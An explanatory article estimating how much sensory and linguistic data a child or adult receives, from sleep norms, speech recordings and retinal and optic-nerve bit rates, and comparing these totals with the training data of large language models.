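# How much sensory data a person takes in by a given age, and what it implies for the data needed to train general intelligence

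## What the estimate is, and why people make it

An estimate of a person's sensory data is a measure, in hours, bits or bytes, of the signals their senses have received by a given age. Psychologists have long made related estimates to study memory. AI researchers now make them too, mostly to compare how much a child and a large language model (a program that learns to predict text, like those behind today's chatbots) have had to learn from.

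Two comparisons of how much data children and language models receive seem to contradict each other. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta before leaving to found the company AMI, told a 2026 technology conference in Paris that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through vision alone, the same amount he gives for all the text on the internet (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*). *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, by the Stanford psychologist Frank (2023), finds that models receive ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as children do.

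LeCun and Frank can both be right about the same child, because LeCun counts bytes of visual signal and Frank counts words. Frank generously estimates the speech around a child at a million words a month. By the fourth birthday that makes 48 million words, or roughly 240 megabytes at five bytes a word, which is about one part in 400,000 of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes. So a child whose eyes had delivered as many bytes as the internet holds in text would still have heard only about 1/400,000 as many words as the internet contains. LeCun and Frank still disagree about which count matters for learning, and these calculations can't resolve that.

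A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a tossed coin landed heads. Eight bits make a byte, enough to store one letter of plain English. A megabyte is a million bytes, and the gigabyte, terabyte and petabyte are each a thousand times larger than the unit before. A petabyte is therefore 10¹⁵ bytes, and LeCun's figure of 10¹⁴ bytes is 100 terabytes. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a city of a million people is two orders of magnitude larger than a town of 10,000.

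Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", for example. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that a token is about 0.8 English words, or 4 bytes of plain text. They measure datasets in tokens because storage size can vary by orders of magnitude depending on how the data is compressed. This variation can also distort comparisons of text with video in bytes.

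Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it might process trillions of tokens of web pages before anyone trains it to answer questions. It relies on self-supervised learning, which uses the data itself to check the model's predictions, so nobody has to label anything. For example, the model might predict the hidden last word of "the kettle is on the stove", and the training program then compares the prediction with the real word. Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data. If one person learns to drive after 20 hours of practice and another needs 200, the first is ten times as sample-efficient at driving.

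### The four factors

Estimates of sensory data are nearly all versions of one multiplication, though many leave out the last two terms:

**data = waking seconds × bit rate × share left after compression × number of lives**

An 18-year childhood contains about 88,000 waking hours, or 317 million seconds. If, for illustration, one megabyte a second passes the point where the data is measured, and a hundredth of it is left after repetition is removed, then 317 terabytes arrive over the childhood and about 3 terabytes remain. Each factor involves a choice that affects a different conclusion about AI.

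| Factor | The choice behind it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Waking seconds | At what age to stop counting, and how much sleep to subtract | Any claim that ties an ability to an amount of experience, such as what a four-year-old can do |
| Bit rate | Where to measure on the path from sense organ to behaviour | Whether a child takes in more or less than a language model, and much of the case for training on video |
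| Share left after compression | What counts as repetition, and which detail a learner can do without | Whether the child's large byte count is an advantage or mostly padding |
| Number of lives | Whether to count one person's experience or also that of the ancestors whose survival shaped the brain | Whether one childhood of data could be enough for a machine that starts from nothing |

Most of the uncertainty is in the bit rate. Reasonable estimates of how long a child is awake differ by less than a factor of two. But a childhood comes to about 400 megabytes at 10 bits a second and 40 petabytes at a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more. Both rates have serious defenders, the low one for what a person's behaviour expresses and the high one for what the light receptors pick up. The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* estimates about 159 petabytes by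 age 30, which, scaled down to four years, is some 200 times LeCun's figure. Its writer calls the estimate a high upper bound and expects compression to remove most of the data.

In a 2023 post, *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, James Betker set out to rebut the common remark that a three-year-old outsmarts language models on a tiny training set. He started with the size of a model's training set and calculated how fast a child would have to take in sensory data to match it. Meta's Llama 65B trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Betker assumed a vocabulary of 65,536 possible tokens, so each token takes 16 bits and the whole training set comes to 22.4 trillion bits. A three-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has lived through 47.3 million waking seconds, so matching the training set would take about 474,000 bits, or 59 kilobytes, a second. A child who takes in more than that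 has had more raw data than the model. Betker thinks vision alone easily exceeds this rate.

Training datasets have grown since Betker's estimate. According to the essay *The sample efficiency black hole*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, frontier models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 30 trillion tokens, Betker's method gives a break-even rate of roughly 1.3 megabytes a second, so it is no longer obvious that a child takes in more data than a model.

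Betker also leaves the third factor at one. He expects the objection that most experience is repetitive, and replies that internet text is repetitive too. That is true, but his comparison counts repeats differently on each side. The size of a training dataset, as Our World in Data (2026) defines it, counts each distinct item once, so a hundred photographs of birds are a hundred items however often the learner goes through them. A sum over waking seconds, however, counts the same kitchen again every morning. Web text contains near-duplicates, so both totals include some repetition, but the amount in each needs to be measured, and Betker takes it for granted.

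### Turing's child machine and the supply of text

Alan Turing (1950) proposed educating a machine like a child in the paper that introduced the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. He came to the idea through a calculation about storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits (1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes). Turing favored the low end and supposed that most of the capacity was used for visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits (125 megabytes), half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to play the game satisfactorily, at least against a blind opponent.

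Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that sixty people working at that pace might finish the whole program in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away, and he wanted a faster method.

His alternative was to program the mind of a child and then teach it. He divided an adult mind into its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped the state at birth would be simple, like a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank pages, and he assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He expected to find a good child machine by trial and error, which he likened to evolution with the experimenter doing the selecting.

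Turing also noted that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments gets, roughly, no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher needs a richer means of communication, such as a language. He was less sure how much the senses matter. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, to show that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Yet at the end of the paper he suggested giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English by pointing at things, or else starting with an abstract activity such as chess. He did not know which approach was right and recommended trying both.

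Developers of language models in effect took a third course and trained their machines on text, and the question of childhood came back as they began to run short of it. Villalobos and colleagues, in the 2024 revision of their paper, found that the training sets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and that the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. They estimated that the indexed web contained 510 trillion tokens of text. After allowing for poor-quality pages and for the gains from training on the same text more than once, they projected that models would be using roughly all the public text available between 2026 and 2032. There are already signs that text is running short. In August 2026 the South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *인터넷 데이터 동났다* ("Internet data has run out"), relayed a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were turning to companies'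 internal chats, emails and meeting recordings.

A shortage of text gives people two different reasons to study a child's intake. LeCun sees vision as a source of data that text-trained models have hardly used. Frank is interested in how few words children learn from, because learning methods closer to theirs could make the existing text go further. How much visual data there is to use depends on the unit of measurement. Villalobos and colleagues also converted the images and video on the web into equivalent text tokens and got about 1,650 trillion, a little over three times the indexed text. That is a useful reserve, but far less than a count of raw bytes would suggest, and the estimate depends heavily on how images are converted into tokens.

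Some researchers want models that learn from human-scale data for reasons other than the supply problem. For Wilcox et al. (2025), one reason is that such models would be more useful for studying how people process language. In their BabyLM Challenge, entrants train a language model on 100 million words or fewer. The challenge is now in its fourth year, according to the call for papers *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026).

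### Data received, learned and needed

Turing guessed that a fully developed mind must store about 10⁹ digits, while LeCun guessed how much data has reached a child's senses, at about 10¹⁴ bytes. People often infer one kind of figure from the other, or infer what a machine would require from either, as if all three were the same quantity.

The amount a person learns can be estimated separately, and Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, have done so for language. They treat learning as a loss of uncertainty. Let R be whatever the learner has to find out, and D the data the learner receives. Then

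**information learned = H[R] − H[R | D]**

where H, the entropy, is the average number of bits it would take to settle the matter, first without the data and then with them. Imagine a child who already has 40,000 concepts and has to match them to 40,000 words. The first correct match picks out one possibility from 40,000, which is worth log₂ 40,000, or about 15.3 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi make estimates in this spirit for the sounds of a language, the forms of its words, their meanings and frequencies, and its grammar. Their best guess for an English-speaking adult is 12.5 million bits in total, of which word meanings account for 12 million. The bounds are wide, from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. Spread over 18 years, the best guess means learning about 1,900 bits a day.

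*The sample efficiency black hole* puts the words a person hears and reads by adulthood at about 200 million tokens. At 4 bytes each, that is 800 megabytes, or about 500 times the 1.5 megabytes of linguistic knowledge that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate. The ratio overstates the waste, since their estimate leaves out the facts, stories and other people's opinions that a person picks up from the same words. For memory as a whole, they cite the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated about 10⁹ bits from performance on memory tasks, the same figure as Turing's. They also cite an estimate of 10²⁰ nerve impulses in the brain over a lifetime, or about 10¹¹ for every bit in Landauer's estimate.

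The information in data limits how much anyone can learn from them, because data cannot, on average, remove more uncertainty than the information they contain. No similar rule determines how much data a machine would need, which depends on how the machine is built, how it learns, and what it must be able to do after training. A childhood's worth of data was evidently enough for a human brain, with whatever evolution had already put there, but it may be too little for a different learner. It may also be more than the brain needed, as Keller's education suggests.

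LeCun concludes from the size of a child's visual intake that machines must learn from something like video, but this follows only if the visual data is a large part of what makes the child intelligent. *The sample efficiency black hole* denies this, arguing that people born without sight or hearing are as generally intelligent as anyone else. Frank's comparison also holds only if children and models are learning to do the same thing. He acknowledges that researchers often test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help, so part of the apparent difference in efficiency may come from the tests.

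## Counting waking hours and words heard

Researchers have asked parents about their children's sleep for decades, which makes waking time the best measured of the four factors. Subtracting the average hours of sleep per day at each age from 24 and adding up the days gives a child's total waking hours.

### Waking hours from birth to 30

Galland, Taylor and colleagues (2012) pooled published studies of sleep from birth to age 12 in *Normal sleep patterns in infants and children*. *Systematic review of the relationships between sleep duration and health indicators* reports their averages as 12.8 hours a day under the age of two and 11.9 hours from two to five. An average child is therefore awake for 11.2 hours a day in the first two years and 12.1 in the next two, or about 17,000 hours by the fourth birthday. Estimates of a four-year-old's sensory data commonly assume 16,000 waking hours,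 which is 11 hours a day, or 58 million seconds in total. The total from the sleep averages is 6% higher, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the bit rate.

Older children sleep less. In a Scottish birth cohort, *Trajectory and Trend of Weight Status, Emotional Wellbeing and Sleep From Infancy* reports average sleep of 10.8 hours at age six, 10.4 at eight and 7.9 at fourteen. *Children's sleep patterns from 0 to 9 years* gives 10 hours for Australian nine-year-olds, and *Sleep duration from infancy to adolescence* gives 8.1 hours at sixteen. A line through these points gives averages of about 10.6 hours between ages four and ten, and 8.5 hours between ten and eighteen.

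There is less evidence about sleep after age 18. *Trajectories of insomnia symptoms and insufficient sleep duration in early adolescents* cites a large American sample in which sleep shortened until 18, then lengthened and levelled off through the late twenties. The eight hours of sleep used in the last row of the table is an assumption.

| Age | Average sleep since the previous row (hours a day) | Waking hours from the sleep norms | Working figure (hours) | Working figure (seconds) |
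|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 4,100 | 4,000 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 12.8 | 8,200 | 8,000 | 2.9 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 11.9 | 17,000 | 16,000 | 5.8 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | 10.6 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 18 | 8.5 | 92,000 | 88,000 | 3.2 × 10⁸ |
| 30 | 8 (assumed) | 162,000 | 158,000 | 5.7 × 10⁸ |

The working figures assume 11 waking hours a day up to age four, 14 from four to 18, and 16 after that. They stay within about 6% of the norms at every age. American children may be even closer to the working figure for 18. According to HealthDay's *Researchers estimate sleep norms for U.S. children*, their average sleep falls only to about nine hours. If it drops from ten hours to nine between the ages of ten and 18, they will have been awake for about 89,000 hours by 18.

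Other counts of the early years are similar. *Sleep‐related disorders in children* gives about 8,000 waking hours by age two, and the BabyView project's *Dataset* page, which describes video recorded from young children's point of view, counts 4,000 hours as one year for a child. For the first year, 4,000 hours is probably a little high, because sleep peaks at around 14 hours a day in the middle of that year. At that rate, a baby is awake for about 3,650 hours before the first birthday and makes up the difference in the second year.

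Sleep varies much more among individual children than the averages do. About 95% of children under two sleep between 9.7 and 15.9 hours a day, and about 95% of those between two and five sleep between 9.9 and 13.8. By the age of four, a child who always slept the fewest hours in these ranges would have been awake for nearly 21,000 hours, and one who always slept the most would have been awake for about 13,000. Few children stay at one extreme for four years, so the real spread in waking hours is smaller.

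Parents may also overstate how long their children sleep. *A different rhythm of life* reports that four-year-olds in a Brazilian cohort slept 10.4 hours a night, plus about 40 minutes of naps, according to their parents. *Establishing normal values for pediatric nighttime sleep measured*, which pools studies that used movement sensors, reports 9.7 hours a night for ages three to five. These are different children, so the comparison is rough. If the sensors are right, a four-year-old is awake about 250 hours a year more than the parents' reports suggest. But the child will spend much of that time lying awake in a dark bedroom, which adds little to what they have seen.

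Two mistakes cause far larger errors than any of this. The first is counting sleep. Counting 24 hours a day gives an 18-year-old 158,000 hours of experience, which is the figure used here for a 30-year-old. The second is assuming that infants are awake as long as adults. Sixteen waking hours a day would give a child 23,000 hours by the age of four, about 45% too many. Betker avoided both mistakes by assuming 12 hours a day for his three-year-old, and his total is within 5% of the norms.

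### Hours of speech and numbers of words

Waking hours are a poor guide to how much language a child hears, because people talk to a child for only part of the day. Dupoux (2018), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, estimates that by the age of four a child has heard between 700 and 4,000 hours of speech, or 8 to 44 million words, depending on the community. Over 16,000 waking hours, that averages 2.6 to 15 minutes of speech an hour.

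The low figure is for Mayan children. The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia may talk to their young children only a third as much as Mayan parents do. Dupoux cites a study that found less than a minute of speech to the child per waking hour, which would add up to fewer than 270 hours by age four.

Children who hear a tenth as much speech as others do not take ten times as long to reach the early milestones. Babies start to babble in well-formed syllables between six and ten months old. If a tenth of the speech meant starting ten times later, Dupoux points out, some would begin at six months and others at five years. The amount of speech does affect vocabulary and the complexity of a child's sentences. Still, children at the bottom of his range can understand speech by age four, so an average from talkative homes overstates how many words a child must hear to reach that point.

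Totals for later ages are extrapolations. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) uses day-long recordings of young children, published by Gilkerson and colleagues in 2017, to estimate that a child hears between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. The top of that range can't be right for speech. By 13 a child has been awake for about 62,000 hours, so a billion words would require about 16,000 words an hour. Dupoux's hours and words imply a speaking rate of about 11,000 words an hour. At that rate, even someone who talked to the child nonstop during all those waking hours would fall well short of a billion words.

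The bottom of the range is easy to reach, since it takes 7.7 million words a year, or 21,000 a day. The BabyLM Challenge uses the same total as its limit on training text. The next table extends the 7.7 million rate to later ages, along with the two ends of Dupoux's range. The last column adds the words from reading one 100,000-word book a week, starting at age ten.

| Words heard per year | By age 4 | By age 13 | By age 18 | By age 18, with a book a week |
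|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million (Dupoux's low end) | 8 million | 26 million | 36 million | 78 million |
| 7.7 million | 31 million | 100 million | 139 million | 180 million |
| 11 million (Dupoux's high end) | 44 million | 143 million | 198 million | 240 million |

A person can reach 200 million words by adulthood by growing up among people who talk a lot, or by hearing a moderate amount and reading heavily. A child who does neither could finish with less than a fifth of that. *The sample efficiency black hole* gives a figure of 200 million tokens, or about 160 million words, which fits the middle row with some reading. All of these totals rest on the large assumption that the early childhood rate continues unchanged for another fourteen years, through school and adolescence.

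Reading makes no difference to a four-year-old's word total, but a teenager who reads a book a week takes in more than 5 million extra words a year. For a child who hears only 2 million words a year, reading that much more than triples the number of words taken in after the age of ten.

### The First 1,000 Days recordings

Until recently, researchers studying what children hear had to work from small samples. In a well-known study, Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded families for an hour a month over about two and a half years, or about 30 hours per family. Deb Roy's Speechome project instead documented a single child's first three years at home. It came before the big advances in deep learning, so its researchers had great trouble analysing the data. It also covered only one home, so it couldn't be used to measure how much homes differ.

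A Princeton team has repeated Roy's approach on a larger scale. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) put cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 American homes with 17 infants. Each home had 4 to 14 devices, which ran for 12 to 14 hours a day. The recordings span February 2022 to May 2025, with a median of 944 days per home, and total about 1.18 million hours.

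Divided by 88,000, that looks like more than 13 childhoods. But the total counts every device separately, so an hour in a home with ten devices counts as ten hours, and most devices spend much of the day recording empty rooms. For the eight homes that the team has analysed fully, the numbers shrink like this:

| What the count includes | Hours, eight homes together |
|---|---|
| Every device, counted separately | about 600,000 |
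| Clock time with at least one device recording | 82,000 |
| Time with the infant detected in a recorded room | 40,000 |
| Time with the infant detected and someone speaking | 32,000 |

The 40,000 hours with an infant present come from eight children and add up to less than half of one childhood. The best-covered child accounts for 7,239 of those hours. At 11 waking hours a day, that child would have been awake for roughly 10,000 hours over the same period, so even for this child, more than a quarter of waking time went unrecorded.

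Human annotators checked the software that found the infants against 100 random minutes from each home. On average, an infant was present and someone was speaking in 76% of the minutes for which the software had reported both, and the software had found 90% of the minutes in which both were true. Together, these rates suggest that the true figure is about 16% below 32,000 hours. The search for infants also skipped most minutes without speech to save computing time, so time a child spent playing quietly alone could go uncounted.

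Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, report 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio for each of the eight children, with transcripts of 6 to 27 million words. Over the median recording period of 960 days, that is 2.3 to 10.3 million words a year. Some of the gap between children comes from shorter recordings and more time away from home, so it exaggerates the difference in how much language surrounds them.

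These hours are not comparable with Dupoux's, so words are the safer unit. Even when conversation was continuous, people in the Princeton homes spoke between 2,670 and 3,806 words an hour, about a third of the 11,000 implied by Dupoux's figures. His hours appear to contain only talk, while an hour of household conversation includes pauses and other activity. At his rate, the longest Princeton transcript would shrink to about 2,500 hours.

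The two sources also count different words, since Dupoux counts speech to the child and the Princeton transcripts include everything said near the child, even conversations between parents. The ranges are almost the same, at 2 to 11 million words a year for Dupoux and 2.3 to 10.3 million for Princeton, though one would expect the Princeton totals to be much higher. The communities differ, and the Princeton devices missed every outing, so subtracting one count from the other won't give the amount of overheard speech. Overheard speech probably matters most in places like the Tsimane villages, where adults say little to infants but talk to each other within earshot.

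Raviv and colleagues estimate that roughly 10 million words a year are spoken around a child they call Coral. When they prepared the recordings to train a learning program, they assumed that every child hears speech for two hours a day in the early months and eight hours a day from 14 months. They based that schedule on estimates by Gilkerson and colleagues and by Bergelson and colleagues (2023) of the most words children hear in a day. The recordings themselves yielded between 3 and 7.5 hours a day. Ten million words a year is therefore a reasonable figure for a child in a talkative home, but too high for an average child.

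Short recordings can be used to estimate how many words a child hears in a year, but they are less reliable for estimating which words. Raviv and colleagues found the same overall pattern in every home, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. But individual words could be far more common in one home than in another, and occasional recordings failed to capture those differences. The figure of 100 million words is therefore a fair description of how much an average child hears, but no real child hears the average mix of words.

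### What room recordings miss

A camera on a kitchen wall films the room from above an infant's eye level. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) cites research using cameras worn by children, which found that an infant's view differs greatly from an adult's and changes as the child learns to move around. A crawling baby might spend a minute looking at the underside of a chair while the wall camera records a family eating breakfast.

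The microphones have a similar problem. For each minute, the Princeton software transcribed the strongest recording from each room and credited the infant with the transcript from the room the infant seemed to be in. Those words counted even if the infant was absorbed in a toy or asleep on someone's shoulder. The software didn't count conversation coming through an open door from the next room.

It isn't clear which words were audible. When two people transcribed the same clips from these homes, their versions differed by about 49 errors per 100 words, and the software's versions differed from the human ones by 51. Much of the speech was faint or in the background, and people disagreed about whether to transcribe it.

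Inattention doesn't change the amount of sensory data an infant receives, because light still reaches the eyes and sound still reaches the ears. But training a model on the wall camera's video gives it different data from the child's, even if the number of hours is the same.

Cameras worn on the child's head, as in BabyView and the earlier SAYCam collection, come closer to the child's own view. But they record where the head points, and the eyes may be looking elsewhere. So far they have also covered much less of each child's life than wall-mounted cameras, which have filmed one child for years. BabyView's second release of 2025 contains 1,428 hours, just over a third of one child's waking year, and that footage is spread across many children.

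### Sleep and replay

Sleep doesn't belong in a count of sensory data, though some people want to include it because the brain uses it to go over the day. Neuroscientists have recorded patterns of activity from waking experience returning during sleep in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. This replay may be essential to learning, but it brings in nothing new through the senses.

Machine learning has the same distinction. A full pass through a training set is called an epoch, and developers of small models often run several. One of the models that Mayer Martins and colleagues use for comparison trained on 100 million words for ten epochs, so it processed a billion words in total. Either number fairly describes the training, but it would be a mistake to compare the billion with the 100 million words that a child has heard.

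Raviv and colleagues built replay into their learning program, which went back over earlier speech at the end of each simulated day. It learned few words from a single pass and needed about 25 to 30 passes. With 25 passes, the program would process 250 million words from the 10 million Coral heard in a year.

Hours of sleep would be a bad measure of replay. Adding them to a four-year-old's total waking hours multiplies that total by about 2.2, which would be correct only if the brain replayed experience all night at its original speed. Nobody knows how many times a child's brain replays a day's experience.

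## Choosing where to measure the bit rate

The second factor in the estimate, the bit rate, depends mainly on where one measures it.

Light lands on the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. There, about 6 million cones and 100 million rods turn it into electrical signals. Cones provide almost all of everyday vision, and rods take over in dim light. Other cells in the retina combine these signals and pass the results to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. On average, each fibre carries signals from about a hundred receptors.

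Some people count visual data at the receptors and others at the optic nerve. The rate is about a billion bits a second at the receptors, about ten million at the optic nerve, and about ten in a person's behaviour. The bit rate of a video file depends on the camera and the compression software as well as on the scene.

### At the receptors

The figure of a billion comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which starts with the voltage of a single cone. The voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts, but it varies by about 1 millivolt between exposures to the same light, so smaller differences can't be used to distinguish one light from another. That leaves about 100 distinguishable levels. If all 100 were equally likely, each reading would carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

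Cones respond slowly, which limits how many useful readings there can be. Their signal contains little above 20 cycles a second, and a signal with that limit can take about 40 independent values a second, two for each cycle. Forty readings of 6.6 bits make about 270 bits a second. Zheng and Meister get this number from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information. For a strong signal, it is approximately

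**capacity = bandwidth × log₂(signal power ÷ noise power)**

Power goes up with the square of voltage, so a voltage ratio of 100 becomes a power ratio of 10,000, and 20 × log₂ 10,000 is again about 270.

Six million cones at that rate produce 1.6 billion bits, or 200 megabytes, a second for each eye. Zheng and Meister leave out the rods and use a round figure of a billion bits a second for all the senses together. The estimate of 40 petabytes for an 18-year childhood is based on that rate.

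A real child's visual input never comes near this upper limit. To reach it, the light on every cone would need to vary over the cone's full range, as fast as the cone could follow, and independently of the light on its neighbours. The view would look something like the static on an untuned television, with specks small enough to land on single cones. A child looking at a white wall gets nearly the same light on thousands of neighbouring cones, and that light barely changes from one second to the next.

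### In the optic nerve

Ganglion cells communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all much the same size, so the information is in their timing. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured how much information the spikes carry in guinea pig retinas. They recorded many cells at once by placing retinas on an array of electrodes, and recorded other cells one at a time.

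The researchers showed the retinas films that imitated four kinds of natural motion: the eye jumping from one point to another, the scene streaming past a moving animal, objects moving by themselves, and the tiny movements the eye makes while fixed on one point. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds, and they repeated it 60 to 100 times.

The repeats let them separate signal from noise. If a cell fires at the same moments in every showing, it is responding to the film. Any variation between showings must be noise, because the film hasn't changed. They divided time into steps of 5 milliseconds and calculated

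**information carried = total entropy − noise entropy**

where total entropy measures how varied the cell's firing is over the whole film, and noise entropy measures how much the firing differs between showings of the same moment.

The average ranged from 6 to 13 bits a second depending on the type of cell, and changed little from film to film. Earlier researchers had often used white noise, a flickering pattern that contains all frequencies equally, and found higher rates. Natural scenes contain mostly slow changes and coarse detail, so the films are a better guide to ordinary vision.

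Koch and colleagues calculated the nerve's total by multiplying each cell type's bit rate by the number of cells of that type, then adding the results. The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres. About 6,000 belong to "brisk-transient" cells, which fire in fast bursts and carry 13 bits a second each, or 78,000 bits a second together. Another 30% belong to types the researchers hadn't identified, so they assigned these cells 9 bits a second, the average for other unclassified cells they had recorded. The total was about 875,000 bits a second.

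Counting the types separately matters because the busiest cells are a small minority. Multiplying the brisk-transient rate by all 100,000 fibres would give 1.3 million bits a second, which is almost 50% too high. The slower cells, which researchers had mostly ignored, carry 64% of the information.

A human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells as a guinea pig's, so Koch and colleagues reasoned that it would send data at roughly the speed of an Ethernet connection. Live Science reported this as about 10 million bits a second. The unrounded figure is 8.75 million for one eye, or 17.5 million for both. These figures assume that human cells carry as much on average as guinea pig cells, which nobody checked for this estimate. If each human cell carries twice as much, perhaps because people see finer detail, the total doubles.

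At 10 million bits a second, an 18-year-old has received about 400 terabytes, a hundredth of the total at the receptors. Even this includes some double counting, because Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, although they knew that neighbouring cells partly repeat each other's signals.

### Capacity, firing rate and information carried

Zheng and Meister also give an estimate for the optic nerve that is over ten times higher. They assume a million fibres, each firing 50 spikes a second at 2 bits a spike, and get 100 million bits a second "or less". The two estimates are compatible because they are for different quantities.

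Consider a ganglion cell that fires 8 spikes a second. Its firing rate is just that, a count of spikes, and it can't become a number of bits until someone works out what a spike is worth. Its coding capacity, as Koch and colleagues define it, is the most information the cell could send while firing at that average rate:

**C = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] ÷ Δt**

Here Δt is the length of a time step, 0.005 seconds, and p is the chance of a spike in any one step, 8 × 0.005 = 0.04. The formula gives about 48 bits a second. It measures how many different patterns the cell could make by placing 8 spikes among the 200 steps in a second.

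Cells carry less information than their capacity allows. In the cells that Koch and colleagues recorded, partly predictable spike patterns wasted an average of 9% of capacity, and noise wasted another 65%. Applying the remaining 26% to the example cell gives about 13 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister use "capacity" more broadly, to mean the highest rate a channel can reach with the best possible input. A better input might make a cell fire faster as well as more reliably. They give the example of a typist, who conveys very little when copying a page that repeats a single letter, however fast she can type. They say that people and neurons rarely work at capacity.

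Most of the gap between 100 million and 8.75 million bits a second comes from the firing rate. Zheng and Meister assume the 50 spikes a second that particularly strong stimuli can produce, while the cell types in the guinea pig study averaged 3 to 8 while the films played. Both estimates put each spike at about 2 bits. That is probably too much for a cell firing 50 times a second, because each spike carries less information when a cell fires more often. Koch and colleagues calculate 1.1 bits a spike at 40 spikes a second, and at that value the nerve's limit would be about 55 million bits a second.

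The distinction between capacity and information also affects claims about how much the retina compresses the image. Dividing the capacity of the cones (1.6 billion) by the information in the nerve (8.75 million) suggests a reduction of about 180 times, but part of that is capacity the cones never used. Zheng and Meister compare capacity with capacity and conclude that the retina reduces the signal at least tenfold.

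### LeCun's two totals

LeCun measures at the optic nerve, and he has published two totals that differ by a factor of ten. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard on 28 March, gave a four-year-old 16,000 waking hours and 2 million optic nerve fibres, a million for each eye. He assumed that each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second:

**57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes**

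In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from earlier the same month, LeCun put the combined rate at about 20 megabytes a second and the total at 10¹⁵ bytes. He described this as the information that had reached the child's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight.

In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, the slides for a seminar at New York University on 10 September, LeCun (2025) kept the same hours and number of fibres but reduced the rate to about 1 byte a second per fibre. That makes 2 megabytes a second and about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes by the age of four. With the lower rate and a larger estimate for text, the child takes in about 20% more data than a language model, rather than 50 times as much. LeCun doesn't explain the new rate in either set of slides.

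LeCun may have changed his figure because he switched from a fibre's capacity to the information it carries. Ten bytes are 80 bits, close to the 100 bits a second that Zheng and Meister give as a fibre's limit. One byte is 8 bits, within the range of 6 to 13 that Koch and colleagues measured. But he may simply have replaced one round number with another.

The later rate has much better support. At 17.5 million bits a second for both eyes together, a child receives 126 terabytes by age four, 10% more than LeCun's 115. For the earlier total to be right, an average fibre would have to carry six times as much data as the busiest type of guinea pig cell, during every waking minute for four years.

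These figures are easy to confuse because some are in bits and others are in bytes. Two optic nerves at the guinea pig rate carry about 17.5 mega*bits* a second, which is only about a ninth of LeCun's original 20 mega*bytes* a second.

### Hearing, touch and the 159-petabyte estimate

The figures so far cover only vision. The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* estimates a rate for every sense and multiplies each by 30 years, or 946 million seconds. The last column corrects the post's arithmetic but keeps its assumptions.

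| Sense | Assumption | Rate | Total in the post | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 130 million receptors at 10 bits a second | 162.5 megabytes/s | 153 petabytes | 154 petabytes |
| Hearing | Stereo sound at CD quality | 0.18 megabytes/s | 0.167 petabytes | 0.167 petabytes |
| Touch | 4 million receptors at 8 bits a second | 4 megabytes/s | 4.73 petabytes | 3.8 petabytes |
| Taste | 10,000 receptors at 3 bits a second | 3.75 kilobytes/s | 0.00035 petabytes | 0.0035 petabytes |
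| Smell | One of a trillion smells each second | 5 bytes/s | 0.000004 petabytes | 0.000005 petabytes |

The writer used 5 megabytes a second for touch, although 32 million bits is 4 megabytes, and misplaced a decimal point in the total for taste. Fixing both errors lowers the overall figure from 158.6 petabytes to 157.7. Leaving out the hours of sleep lowers it further, to about 95 petabytes.

The vision row also assumes that receptors fire ten times a second and that each firing is worth one bit. But a receptor's voltage varies continuously, as Zheng and Meister explain, and only later cells fire. The post's 1.3 billion bits a second is close to the 1.6 billion for the cones of one eye, but mostly by luck, because the large majority of the 130 million receptors are rods, which Zheng and Meister leave out.

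Vision makes up about 97% of the post's total, so large errors in the other rows would hardly change it. Hearing would need a rate 900 times higher to match vision, and touch would need one 40 times higher.

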